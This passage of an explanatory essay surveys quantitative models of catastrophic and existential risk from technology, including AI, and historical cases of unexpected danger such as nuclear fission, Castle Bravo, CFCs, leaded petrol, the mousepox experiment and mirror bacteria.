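Suppose that 10,000 people have access to a catastrophic technology, that one in a million of them would try to use it each year, and that 10 per cent of attempts succeed. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.1 per cent a year, or about 9.5 per cent over a century (1 − 0.999^100). If a million people have access and nothing else changes, the risk is about 10 per cent a year, and a catastrophe within the century is nearly certain. A defence that stops 99 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed brings the annual risk back to 0.1 per cent.

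The three factors correspond to the wider-access, willing-user and attack-advantage beliefs. The no-brakes belief is that nobody can reliably lower any of the factors.

A tenfold cut in any factor has the same effect, so a society that cannot change people's motives can restrict access or improve its defences instead. But if the defence stays fixed, the hazard rises as access grows. If the number of people with access rises by 10 per cent a year, it grows a hundredfold in about 48 years, which cancels the benefit of stopping 99 per cent of attacks. To hold the hazard constant for another 48 years, the defence would have to stop 99.99 per cent of attacks by the end of that period.

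The example treats the factors as separate, but in practice they affect one another. People who gain access late are probably less skilled than the pioneers, so more of their attempts would fail. But the pioneers have usually had years of supervised training, which may screen out some dangerous people, and a cheap version of the technology would remove that screen. Expanding access from 10,000 people to a million could therefore raise the hazard by much less than a hundredfold, or by more than that.

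### Sotos on the lifetime of civilizations

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applies a version of this formula to every civilization in the galaxy. E is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending their civilization, and P is the chance that each of them triggers it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that the civilization survives for y years is (1 − P) raised to the power E × y, and its median lifetime is about 0.7 / (E × P) years.

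Sotos assumes that E and P stay constant, that everyone acts independently, and that the weapon never fails, so its first use ends the civilization. E includes only those who could both make and deliver the weapon. For nuclear weapons, he puts E at about two, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilization to have a median lifetime of at least 1,000 years, each leader's chance of starting a civilization-ending war would then have to be below about one in 2,900 a year.

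To estimate how large E could become with biotechnology, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, for papers on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which roughly 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. He thinks a few new discoveries could quickly bring E to 10,000. If each of those 10,000 people had a one in ten million chance of acting in a year, civilization's median lifetime would be about 700 years, and the risk would reach 1 per cent after ten years. He concludes that human civilization's median survival time is decades to centuries, even if people are fairly well behaved.

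That conclusion depends mostly on P, for which Sotos has no data. With E at 180,000, the median lifetime is about 39 years if P is one in ten million and about 3,900 years if P is one in a billion. The author count is based on data, but it counts people who have published on genetics, and Sotos accepts that far fewer are engineering organisms. As far as anyone knows, none of them can end civilization today. So the count shows how many people might have the relevant skills if someone discovered a weapon that could end civilization.

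The model also bears on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of other civilizations. After 80 median lifetimes, only one civilization in 10<sup>24</sup> would survive, and the visible universe has roughly 10<sup>24</sup> stars. But this explanation works only if all civilizations are about equally dangerous to themselves. If one in a million were a thousand times safer than the rest, nearly all of those safer civilizations would still exist, so about one in a million of all civilizations would survive.

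The same point applies to a single civilization that does not know its own hazard. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0.01 per cent or 1 per cent a year. The average is about 0.5 per cent, and a civilization with exactly that hazard would have a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. But the civilization in this example has a chance of about 45 per cent, because half the time its hazard is low and it probably survives. Sotos notes that differences between people within one civilization have the opposite effect, since one person who is certain to act is enough to end it. Uncertainty about the overall hazard matters more for long-range forecasts. A constant hazard makes catastrophe certain eventually, but people who do not know the hazard should be much less confident about when catastrophe will come.

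### The unilateralist's curse

The willing-user belief covers honest mistakes as well as malice. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) explains how mistakes become likely when any one of several well-meaning groups can act for all of them. In one of its examples, most members of a research team think a dangerous discovery is too risky to publish, but one member disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

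Suppose that ten groups could each release a technology that would do more harm than good, and that each independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to release it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40 per cent. With fifty groups, that chance rises to about 92 per cent. The group that acts is usually the one with the most optimistic estimate of the technology's value, and therefore probably the one that is most wrong.

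This calculation assumes that the groups err independently. If they all relied on the same faulty study, they would all go ahead or all hold back, and the chance would stay at 5 per cent. Real groups read much of the same literature, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity, under which each group gives some weight to the others' views before acting. If the ten groups agreed to go ahead only when at least six were in favour, the chance of going ahead by mistake would fall to about three in a million, again assuming independence. But if every group had a veto and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, the ten would block a good project 40 per cent of the time.

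### How the offence-defence balance scales

The models so far treat the chance that an attack succeeds as fixed, but it depends on how much attackers and defenders invest. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) argue that a technology which helps both sides equally can change the balance between them, contrary to a common assumption. In their models of ground invasions and of attacks on software, growing investment by both sides first favours the attacker and later the defender.

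In a ground war, a small army cannot cover a long border, so a small attacking force can find a gap. As both armies grow, the defender can eventually hold the whole border. Software has a similar pattern because a program contains a limited number of flaws, which attackers try to find and exploit while defenders try to find and repair them.

Suppose a program has ten flaws, and that each side independently finds any given flaw with the same probability. The attacker gets in by finding at least one flaw that the defender has missed. If the probability of finding each flaw is 1 per cent, the attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of getting in. At 10 per cent the attacker's chance is 61 per cent, and at 50 per cent it is 94 per cent. It then falls, returning to about 10 per cent when the probability of finding each flaw is 99 per cent. So a tool that improves both sides' searches could make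 a society less safe for years and then much safer.

The later, safer stage depends on defenders finding nearly every flaw. If the program has 1,000 flaws, finding 99 per cent of them is no longer enough, because the attacker almost certainly knows one of the rest. Defenders would have to find about 99.99 per cent to reduce the attacker's chance to 10 per cent. Living things may be even harder to defend this way. Sotos notes that the influenza A virus has about 12 trillion variants that differ at three points in its genome, though only a small fraction of them would work as viruses or differ in their effects. If defenders had to prepare for each threat separately, they might never reach the stage that favours them. Broad measures, such as protective equipment that works against many pathogens, avoid this problem.

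Garfinkel and Dafoe's result weakens the belief that attack has the advantage over defence as a general law. Attack may have the advantage at one level of investment and lose it at another, and the level at which this happens differs between technologies. But the result offers little reassurance where a single successful attack would be catastrophic, because society must first survive the stage in which attack has the advantage.

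### Whether faster invention brings antidotes sooner

Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* uses Bostrom's urn to reach the opposite conclusion. Tabarrok assumes that every dangerous technology has at least one antidote, such as a vaccine, a stronger building, or enough wealth to pay for protection, and that a society which had discovered every possible technology would be safe. Under these assumptions, the danger comes from discovering technologies in the wrong order, and he argues that wider and faster progress both reduce it.

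He uses "wider progress" to mean more people drawing from the urn at once. His simplest case is an urn with one black ball and one white ball that is its antidote. Someone who draws one ball at a time has an even chance of drawing the black ball first and facing the danger without the antidote. Drawing both at once avoids this.

Drawing several balls at once works well when the urn holds two balls but hardly at all when it holds many. Suppose the urn holds 1,000 balls, including one danger and one antidote, and people draw ten at a time. The chance that both come out in the same handful is about 0.9 per cent, so the chance of having the antidote in time rises only from 50 per cent to about 50.5 per cent. Having many possible antidotes helps far more. If nine inventions could each neutralize the danger, it would come before all of them only one time in ten. So the strength of this argument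 depends mostly on how many antidotes a typical danger has.

If all technological progress speeds up by the same factor, discoveries come in the same order, with shorter gaps between them. Suppose a danger would arrive in 20 years and its antidote in 30, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in each year between. The chance of catastrophe over those ten years is 65 per cent. At double speed, the danger arrives in 10 years and the antidote in 15, and the chance falls to 41 per cent. Tabarrok is right that speeding everything up brings later technologies forward by more years than earlier ones.

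But not every antidote speeds up with science. Countries have to build factories, train staff, pass laws and agree on treaties, which may take as long as before. If the antidote still arrived in year 30 while the danger came in year 10, people would be exposed for 20 years, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 88 per cent. The argument also does not apply to a danger that destroys civilization as soon as someone discovers it, because civilization would not survive to benefit from a shorter gap.

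Accelerating all technology shortens exposure to danger without changing the order in which dangers and defences arrive, and it backfires when defences depend on something slower than discovery. Tabarrok's assumption that every danger has an antidote is a guess, though he thinks it almost certain because technology is so powerful and adaptable. Sotos thinks some attacks may have no possible defence because they exploit processes that living things need to survive.

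### Growth as a way out of danger

Economists have built similar reasoning into models of growth. The most developed is in Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), which begins by separating two kinds of risk. State risk comes from having a technology, as with a stockpile of nuclear weapons that somebody might use in any year. Transition risk comes from developing one, as with an experiment that might go wrong.

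If state risk is the only risk, faster technological progress improves the chance of survival. The total risk, X, is the hazard at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels, and the chance of surviving forever is e<sup>−X</sup>. Moving faster shortens the time at every level, so it lowers X, unless X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at either speed. Stopping is the worst choice, because a constant hazard, however small, eventually causes a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that even a disaster that returned the world to its state in 1924 might not make it safer in the long run, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

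This argument gives no reason to expect that later technologies will be safer, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard. A poor society has better uses for its money and accepts the risk. As it grows richer, extra consumption matters less to people and staying alive matters more, so the government spends a larger share on safety. The hazard rises at first and later falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed that pollution follows it.

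The key parameter, γ (gamma), measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When it is above 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, so a very rich society has little to gain except survival. In the model, long-run survival is possible only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a typical estimate in macroeconomics.

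In their illustration, the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of surviving forever. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. So even in a model that favours acceleration, gaining a decade of progress changes the chance of survival very little. The 65 per cent is not a forecast, because they chose some of the parameters to make the graph clear and took today's hazard from a figure that economists often cite.

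Transition risk makes the result less certain. If each experiment carries the same risk whenever people run it, speed doesn't affect the total risk, and only stopping permanently would reduce it. If running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, speed raises the total risk. A government that responds well can reverse this effect, because some precautions, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, protect against many experiments for the same cost as one. Other precautions, such as safety equipment, must be paid for separately in each laboratory.

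Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which faster technological progress increases risk. Suppose protective policies improve at a rate that doesn't depend on technology, but fast enough to outpace the growing danger from it. Cumulative risk is then finite. If technology accelerates enough and the policies do not, cumulative risk becomes infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero. Tabarrok's argument has the same weakness. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their main result requires either a balanced acceleration or a government that responds roughly as it should.

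Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, find that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, a society can have both more consumption and less danger by growing faster. A business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), took the paper to mean that people should outrun risk and that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. The passages it reprints are more cautious. According to one, faster growth increases transition risk when the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. A positive risk-minimizing rate is an argument against stopping growth forever, but it could still be lower than today's rate.

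### The "time of perils"

Philosophers now use the term "time of perils" for the dangerous passage that Sagan described. On this view, the risk is high today but will fall if people learn to manage destructive technology. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that many people who worry about existential risk need this view to be true but have given little reason to believe it.

His argument starts with the value of making one century safer. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, forever. Humanity can then expect to survive about four more centuries. Removing all the risk from the present century adds only one, because the danger returns in the next. If the risk is instead 20 per cent in this century and 0.1 per cent in each one after it, humanity can expect about 800 more centuries, and removing the present risk adds about 200. A high estimate of risk therefore makes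 prevention enormously valuable only when combined with the assumption that safety, once achieved, will last.

Thorstad's point applies to the argument that progress leads to ruin, because the seven beliefs give reasons to expect danger to last. If hidden dangers keep appearing and access keeps widening, it is not clear why the hazard would fall. Someone who holds all seven beliefs and also expects thousands of safe centuries has to explain what will make the hazard fall.

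The Kuznets curve is one possible explanation. Aschenbrenner developed it in a paper that was circulating in draft by late 2019. In the 2020 version, he warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research becomes much harder. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve argument the best one for a time of perils but objects that the 2020 model treats consumption as the source of risk. The most worrying risks probably come from technology, so consuming less would do little to reduce them.

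Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model avoids this criticism. The hazard in this model rises with the level of technology, and the government lowers it by banning risky methods or paying for protection. This answers part of the objection, but they still assume that a society could always reduce the hazard by spending all its additional wealth on protection. That may be true of pollution or laboratory accidents, but it is less obviously true of a cheap weapon that a few people would use whatever the consequences. If the assumption is false, the model provides no route to survival.

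Another difficulty is that Aschenbrenner's draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, models a single planner, so it leaves out the arms races that von Neumann and Bostrom thought most important. In an online discussion of the draft, one commenter argues that fear of being conquered can make countries spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. The time of perils therefore remains a hypothesis with a plausible economic mechanism but little direct evidence.

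### How much risk is worth taking

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in exchange for the benefits of AI, and so when to continue rapid AI progress and when to stop. Suppose that going ahead multiplies the value of people's remaining lives but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Going ahead is worthwhile if the value of life with AI, multiplied by the chance of surviving, exceeds the value of life without it.

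The result again depends on γ. In slides summarizing the findings, Jones (2025) reports that people with a γ of 1 would accept a 33 per cent risk of extinction. With a γ of 2 or 3, they would accept at most 2 per cent, because at those values people who are already comfortable gain little from being much richer. But if AI also cured cancer and heart disease, halving death rates, even people with a γ of 3 would accept about 25 per cent. This is because, in the model, dying from AI is no worse for an individual than dying from cancer, so only the total risk of death matters.

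This last step shows how much the answer depends on whose interests count. Extinction and cancer may be equally bad for the person who dies, but extinction also prevents every later generation from existing. Someone who gives weight to those generations would accept only a much smaller risk in exchange for better medicine. The choice in the calculation is also all or nothing, although people could pause while they learn to make AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an extension written for effective altruists, covers such pauses. Its author reported a coding error in August 2025, and in the corrected results some delay was best for some parameter values.

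In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) moves from accepting risk to paying to reduce it. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's income per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight. The value of a life is based on policy and behaviour, but the size of the risk and how much spending would reduce it are expert guesses.

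### Clancy on the returns to science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), Matt Clancy, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares the benefits of a year of scientific progress with the danger it might bring. He supposes that science will soon let small groups engineer much deadlier viruses, starting a biological "time of perils". An extra year of science makes people richer and healthier, but also brings that period forward by a year.

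Clancy first works through a simple version in which a parent can delay science by one year and cares about a child and a grandchild. Without the delay, each descendant faces an extra year of danger, with an added chance d of dying. The benefits of science arrive slowly, so only the grandchild enjoys them. Clancy estimates that they raise the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing by about 0.13 per cent through higher income and 0.26 per cent through longer life. The added risk and the benefits balance when 2d equals the total of 0.39 per cent, which makes d about 0.2 per cent a year.

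In Clancy's fuller models, which follow the whole population, the break-even rate is between 0.13 and 0.15 per cent. The upper figure is equivalent to one and a half times the Covid-19 deaths of 2021 every year. Clancy compares this with predictions from a forecasting tournament, which imply that the danger will raise yearly mortality by between about 0.002 and 0.04 per cent. Both figures are below the break-even rate, so science is clearly worthwhile on either.

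Clancy's result can change once he includes extinction, because extinction also eliminates everything that would have come later. Superforecasters, who have good records on short-term questions, gave answers that imply an extinction risk of about 0.00016 per cent a year. At that rate, delaying science makes sense only if the future is worth more than about 19,000 years of the world's present wellbeing, or more than 90,000 in one version of the model. The specialists' answers imply a risk of about 0.023 per cent a year, which lowers the threshold to between roughly 100 and 500 years. Many people who care about future generations would value the future more highly than that. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' estimates.

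He also considers racing to safety. Medical research tends to focus on the diseases that do the most harm, and it turned to AIDS and Covid-19 very quickly once they became crises. If science responded to engineered diseases in the same way, faster progress would bring both the danger and the remedy sooner, and people would be exposed for less time. These cases are good evidence that researchers respond to diseases that have already appeared, but weaker evidence about a disease so severe that there would be no time to respond.

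Clancy's method is useful because it gives sceptics and pessimists a number to disagree about. But he models science as a single quantity that a society can have more or less of, so he leaves out the possibility that a society could speed up vaccines without speeding up the engineering of viruses.

### Models of AI development in 2026

Two papers from November 2026 do separate protective from dangerous research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models an AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, making its systems more capable and making them safer. In his model, safety research builds a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later system.

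The hazard in Gan's model also has a part that depends on time and a part that depends on progress. A powerful system is dangerous for as long as it runs, and building a stronger one is dangerous however slowly a company does it. Slowing down therefore increases the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, unless people use the extra time to learn how to make AI safer. The key parameter is then the productivity of safety research, which Gan notes nobody has measured.

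In Gan's main scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of it. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then considers a company that puts all its computing power into safety research before following its original path. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a year's delay lets the company do the planned research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. One version of this policy reduces the risk to 8 per cent, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

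If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can both meet Gan's monthly limit on risk and avoid falling more than a year behind.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines who should give up computing power for safety research. Taking it only from customers, and taking more of it early on, cuts the risk from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying any advance. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, the same approach cuts it to 14 per cent. These figures depend on the same assumed productivity. Still, they show that a society can change the risk a great deal by redirecting effort without changing the speed of progress, a possibility that Tabarrok's argument for faster progress and Clancy's model largely leave out.

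### Measured and guessed inputs

All of these models combine things that people have measured with things that nobody can yet measure.

| Input | Measured | Guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Access | How many people have published on genetic techniques | How many could carry out a catastrophic attack from start to finish |
| Willingness | How often people have attempted smaller attacks | How many would use a weapon that could end civilization |
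| Defence | How well particular protections work against known threats | How well they would work against a weapon nobody has built |
| Benefits of progress | Growth in income and life expectancy | How much of it comes from science, and whether it will continue |
| Value of safety | What governments pay to save a life | What future generations are worth |
| Safety research | How much money and computing power it uses | How much danger it removes |

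Clancy's conclusions depend far more on guesses about extinction risk than on measurements. He thinks the break-even rate in his simple calculation is probably right to within a factor of two, since it depends mostly on income and life expectancy. But the specialists and superforecasters whose predictions he uses differ by a factor of about 140 on the yearly risk of extinction. Better economic data would do almost nothing to narrow that gap, but evidence about how many people could carry out an attack, and how many would want to, might narrow it somewhat.

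## Historical discoveries that turned out more dangerous than expected

Formal models assume that dangerous technologies will keep appearing. The main evidence for this is a few historical cases in which scientists found a danger they had not expected or had thought unlikely. People who hold the dual-use and hidden-danger beliefs cite the same cases, so the details matter, and some popular versions are wrong.

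### Nuclear fission

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason to think so, because the method physicists then used to split nuclei took far more energy than it released. They fired charged particles at the nuclei, which repelled them, so nearly all the particles missed.

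In London, Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech. He knew that neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could keep doubling. Eighty doublings turn one neutron into about 10<sup>24</sup>, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

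Szilard did not know which element would behave this way. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and split some of the nuclei, but thought it had made new, heavier elements. In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch then explained that the uranium nucleus had broken in two. The United States destroyed Hiroshima with a fission bomb in August 1945, less than seven years after Hahn and Strassmann's discovery.

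Another often-quoted misjudgement came at the end of that period, when Admiral William Leahy, the most senior US military officer, told President Truman that the bomb was "the biggest fool thing we have ever done" and would never go off. As Nielsen points out, Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy. But his expertise was in chemical explosives, and the physicists building the bomb expected it to work. His mistake is mostly evidence that experts in a neighbouring field can be badly wrong.

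Rutherford's mistake is better evidence for the hidden-danger belief, because nobody knew more about nuclei than he did. He was right about the methods he knew for releasing nuclear energy, but he wrongly thought that nobody would soon find a better one. Some people had imagined the danger, though. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, which Szilard had read. But nobody in 1930 could have explained how such a bomb might work.

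### Two calculations about hydrogen bombs

The physicists who worried in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere soon concluded that it would not. Konopinski and his colleagues re-examined the question for larger bombs in 1946. Nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, but the reaction spreads only if it heats the surrounding air faster than the air loses energy as radiation. They found that the losses were greater, even under assumptions that favoured ignition. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Later tests, some of them thousands of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, did not ignite the atmosphere.

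In March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had believed that lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the fuel, would do nothing, but it turned into tritium, which feeds the fusion reaction. Nielsen notes that the extra 9 megatons equalled about 600 Hiroshima bombs. More than a thousand people received serious doses of radiation from the fallout, and the number of deaths is still in dispute. According to Nielsen, the United States denied having harmed the people of the Marshall Islands until the physicist Joseph Rotblat published a paper proving otherwise.

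Two differences help explain why the physicists were right about ignition but wrong about the yield of Castle Bravo. To rule out ignition, they only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains by a reasonable margin, so moderate errors in the data would not have changed the answer. Predicting the yield required knowing every reaction that mattered, and they left out one involving lithium-7. They had also examined ignition for years as an open question, whereas they thought they already knew how lithium-7 would behave. Castle Bravo is a real example of what Bostrom warned about, a calculation that looks sound but contains a mistake.

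Castle Bravo is weaker evidence of hidden danger than it first appears. The designers meant to build an enormously destructive weapon, and its yield was two and a half times what they expected. The area that a blast destroys grows more slowly than the yield, so the destroyed area would have been about 1.8 times as large as they expected. The worse surprise was the amount of fallout, but fallout was already a known hazard.

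### CFCs and leaded petrol

The American engineer Thomas Midgley played a leading part in inventing both leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1921 his team at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. In 1928 he helped develop CFCs as refrigerants to replace poisonous or flammable gases.

CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out only in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning every spring, by far more than models had predicted. The chemists who developed CFCs as refrigerants in 1928 could not realistically have foreseen this, since nobody yet had a good theory of how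 the ozone layer formed.

People had already known for centuries that lead was poisonous when it was first added to petrol. In 1924 several workers making the additive died of lead poisoning, and the next year public health experts warned the US government about exhaust fumes. The manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925 but resumed them in 1926, after a government committee found no grounds for a ban. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

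Nielsen groups leaded petrol and CFCs with Castle Bravo, as dangers latent in nature that people understood too late. This description fits CFCs well but leaded petrol poorly. With leaded petrol, ignorance of the danger was less of an obstacle than the fact that, as Nielsen also observes, the benefits looked large and the harms were easy to contest. The history of leaded petrol is therefore better evidence for the no-brakes belief than for the hidden-danger belief.

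### Mousepox

In the late 1990s, Australian researchers were trying to develop a virus that would control mouse plagues by making the mice infertile. They modified mousepox, a relative of smallpox that does not cause disease in humans. The modified virus suppressed the animals' immune systems and killed them.

Later accounts of the experiment differ. Jackson, Ramsay and colleagues (2001), in *Expression of mouse interleukin-4 by a recombinant ectromelia virus*, reported "high mortality" in mice genetically resistant to mousepox and "significant mortality" in recently immunized resistant mice. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, all ten mice in the experimental sample died, as did more than 60 per cent of the vaccinated ones. *Dual-use decision making* appears to swap these figures, giving 100 per cent for vaccinated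 mice and 60 per cent for resistant ones. Nielsen has dated the accident to 2004, and in a later essay he put the death rate among vaccinated mice at 100 per cent.

That last figure may come from different research. According to CIDRAP News' *Scientists research antidotes to super mousepox virus* (2003), a team in St. Louis deliberately built on the Australian work to look for treatments. All the mice that received only a vaccine died. The team also found two combinations of treatments that saved mice, although its leader, Mark Buller, thought neither would be practical against a real attack.

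The Australian result was also less surprising than the word "accidental" suggests. The researchers had told two review committees beforehand that a lethal virus was possible but unlikely. According to the Federation of American Scientists, neither committee raised any concern beyond routine containment. Ron Jackson, who led the work, also said that four earlier papers had described similar effects in related viruses. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) report in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that another group at the same institution thought the outcome was predictable.

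So the experts had thought of the danger but judged it too unlikely to act on. Lewis and colleagues consider the worst case, in which someone releases a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus, a threat to civilization. The danger to people is an inference, though, because an experiment on mice cannot establish what such a virus would do to humans.

### Mirror bacteria

Scientists warned about mirror bacteria before anyone had built one. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. All known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, explain that one could not evolve from existing organisms, because life would have to start over.

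Mirror life at first attracted more enthusiasm than fear. In the book *Regenesis*, Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church proposed that it would be self-contained. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that they expected it neither to affect other organisms nor to catch their diseases. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, and JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* lists Church among them. They had come to see the same isolation as a danger, because nothing may be able to stop an organism that others cannot infect or digest.

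A 1992 letter to *Science* had already predicted that mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack" from normal life (quoted in Smith, 2025, *Opening remarks* to a workshop on the subject). Biologists therefore had the essential idea for three decades before a large group of them worked through the consequences.

Nobody is close to making a mirror bacterium. Researchers have made mirror proteins, mirror genetic material and some of the enzymes that copy it, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). A mirror ribosome, the structure that would build a mirror cell's proteins, is much harder to make, and nobody has yet assembled a living cell, mirror or ordinary, from non-living parts. Cooper and Sweere think mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within a few decades. Some scientists doubt that anyone could make one soon, according to MIT Technology Review's *No one’s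 sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. But the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that continued progress could make the work cheaper and allow more people to try it, according to BBC Science Focus.

The case for danger depends on whether mirror bacteria would multiply faster than they die. They would grow slowly, because they could not use most of the sugars and amino acids around them, but they could live on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol. They would also die less often. Viruses, which kill more bacteria than anything else does, could not reproduce inside a mirror cell, and microbes that eat bacteria would struggle to digest one. If mirror bacteria could outgrow their losses in some environment, they would spread and then evolve to feed better.

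Immune systems would probably also miss mirror bacteria, because they recognize bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, which would be reversed. Cooper and Sweere compare this with inherited disorders that disable one part of human immunity. Two such disorders kill at least 40 per cent of patients despite aggressive treatment, and mirror bacteria would probably evade more of the immune system than either disorder disables. They admit the analogy is imperfect. Cooper signed the 2024 warning, and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which supports work on the risk, so both are committed to one side of the debate.

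There is some disagreement about whether mirror organisms could find enough food in the wild and evade immune defenses. A recent modelling study concluded that they would find too little usable food, according to Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life*. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* points out that some ordinary bacteria have coats containing mirror amino acids, and that mammals can make antibodies against them. It concludes that the immune system is "not completely defenseless", though relying on this response would be far from ideal. It is also uncertain how well antibiotics would work. Cooper and Sweere expect some existing ones to be effective, but *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* suggests that others would work less well.

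The argument about immunity is stronger than the prediction of worldwide spread, because researchers have already tested how immune systems respond to mirror molecules. Nobody has measured how fast mirror bacteria would grow and die in soils, seas and hosts, and the prediction of spread depends on those rates. Researchers can test it indirectly, without creating mirror bacteria, by feeding ordinary bacteria mirror nutrients. By symmetry, these bacteria face the same problem as mirror bacteria feeding on ordinary nutrients.

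### Whether the benefits could have come without the dangers

Nielsen's main historical example of the dual-use belief is quantum mechanics. In 2025 he wrote that nobody could have had its benefits without the weapons, but a year later he wrote only that it is hard to see how anyone could have.

The weaker wording is more accurate. Physicists had the main theory by the late 1920s. The transistor, invented in 1947, depended on understanding how electrons move through solids, and its inventors did not need to know about fission. The bomb depended on facts about nuclei that mostly came from experiments, and then on a wartime project that cost more than $20 billion in today's money. It is easy to imagine people still having computers if governments had never paid for that project.

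It is hard to imagine physicists understanding matter well enough to make transistors but staying ignorant of nuclei for long. The same theory applies to both, and many of the same people worked on both. Quantum mechanics is therefore good evidence that helpful and harmful knowledge arrive together, but weaker evidence that helpful and harmful technologies must. Governments have a chance to intervene between the discovery and the technology, and Bostrom's "easy nukes" story is frightening because in it they lose that chance.

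Benefit and harm are harder to separate in some parts of biology. Nielsen observes that people who design viruses to deliver gene therapies have to learn how to control immune evasion and harmful side effects. Someone who knows how to reduce these can often increase them too. In other cases people have separated the two quite well. For example, manufacturers found other refrigerants and other ways to stop engines knocking. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes symposia in Japan where researchers hoped that mirror biology would lead to new drugs and longer-lasting antibodies. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules without a living mirror cell, so at least part of that benefit may not require the dangerous organism.

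Nielsen admits that his dial comparison does not directly fit nuclear weapons, since a chain reaction is a sudden change rather than more or less of something familiar. He also sees no reason in principle why deeper understanding should produce more good than bad, or the reverse. He calls this an empirical question about the structure of reality, and thinks progress so far suggests only that good and bad are thoroughly mixed.

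Judged by the record so far, science has done more good than harm. Average life expectancy worldwide has risen from a little over 30 years in 1900 to more than 70, and science contributed greatly to that. But an average is a poor guide to the worst case. A century of medical progress could outweigh every harm technology has done so far and still not outweigh one catastrophe that killed most people.

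### How people chose the cases

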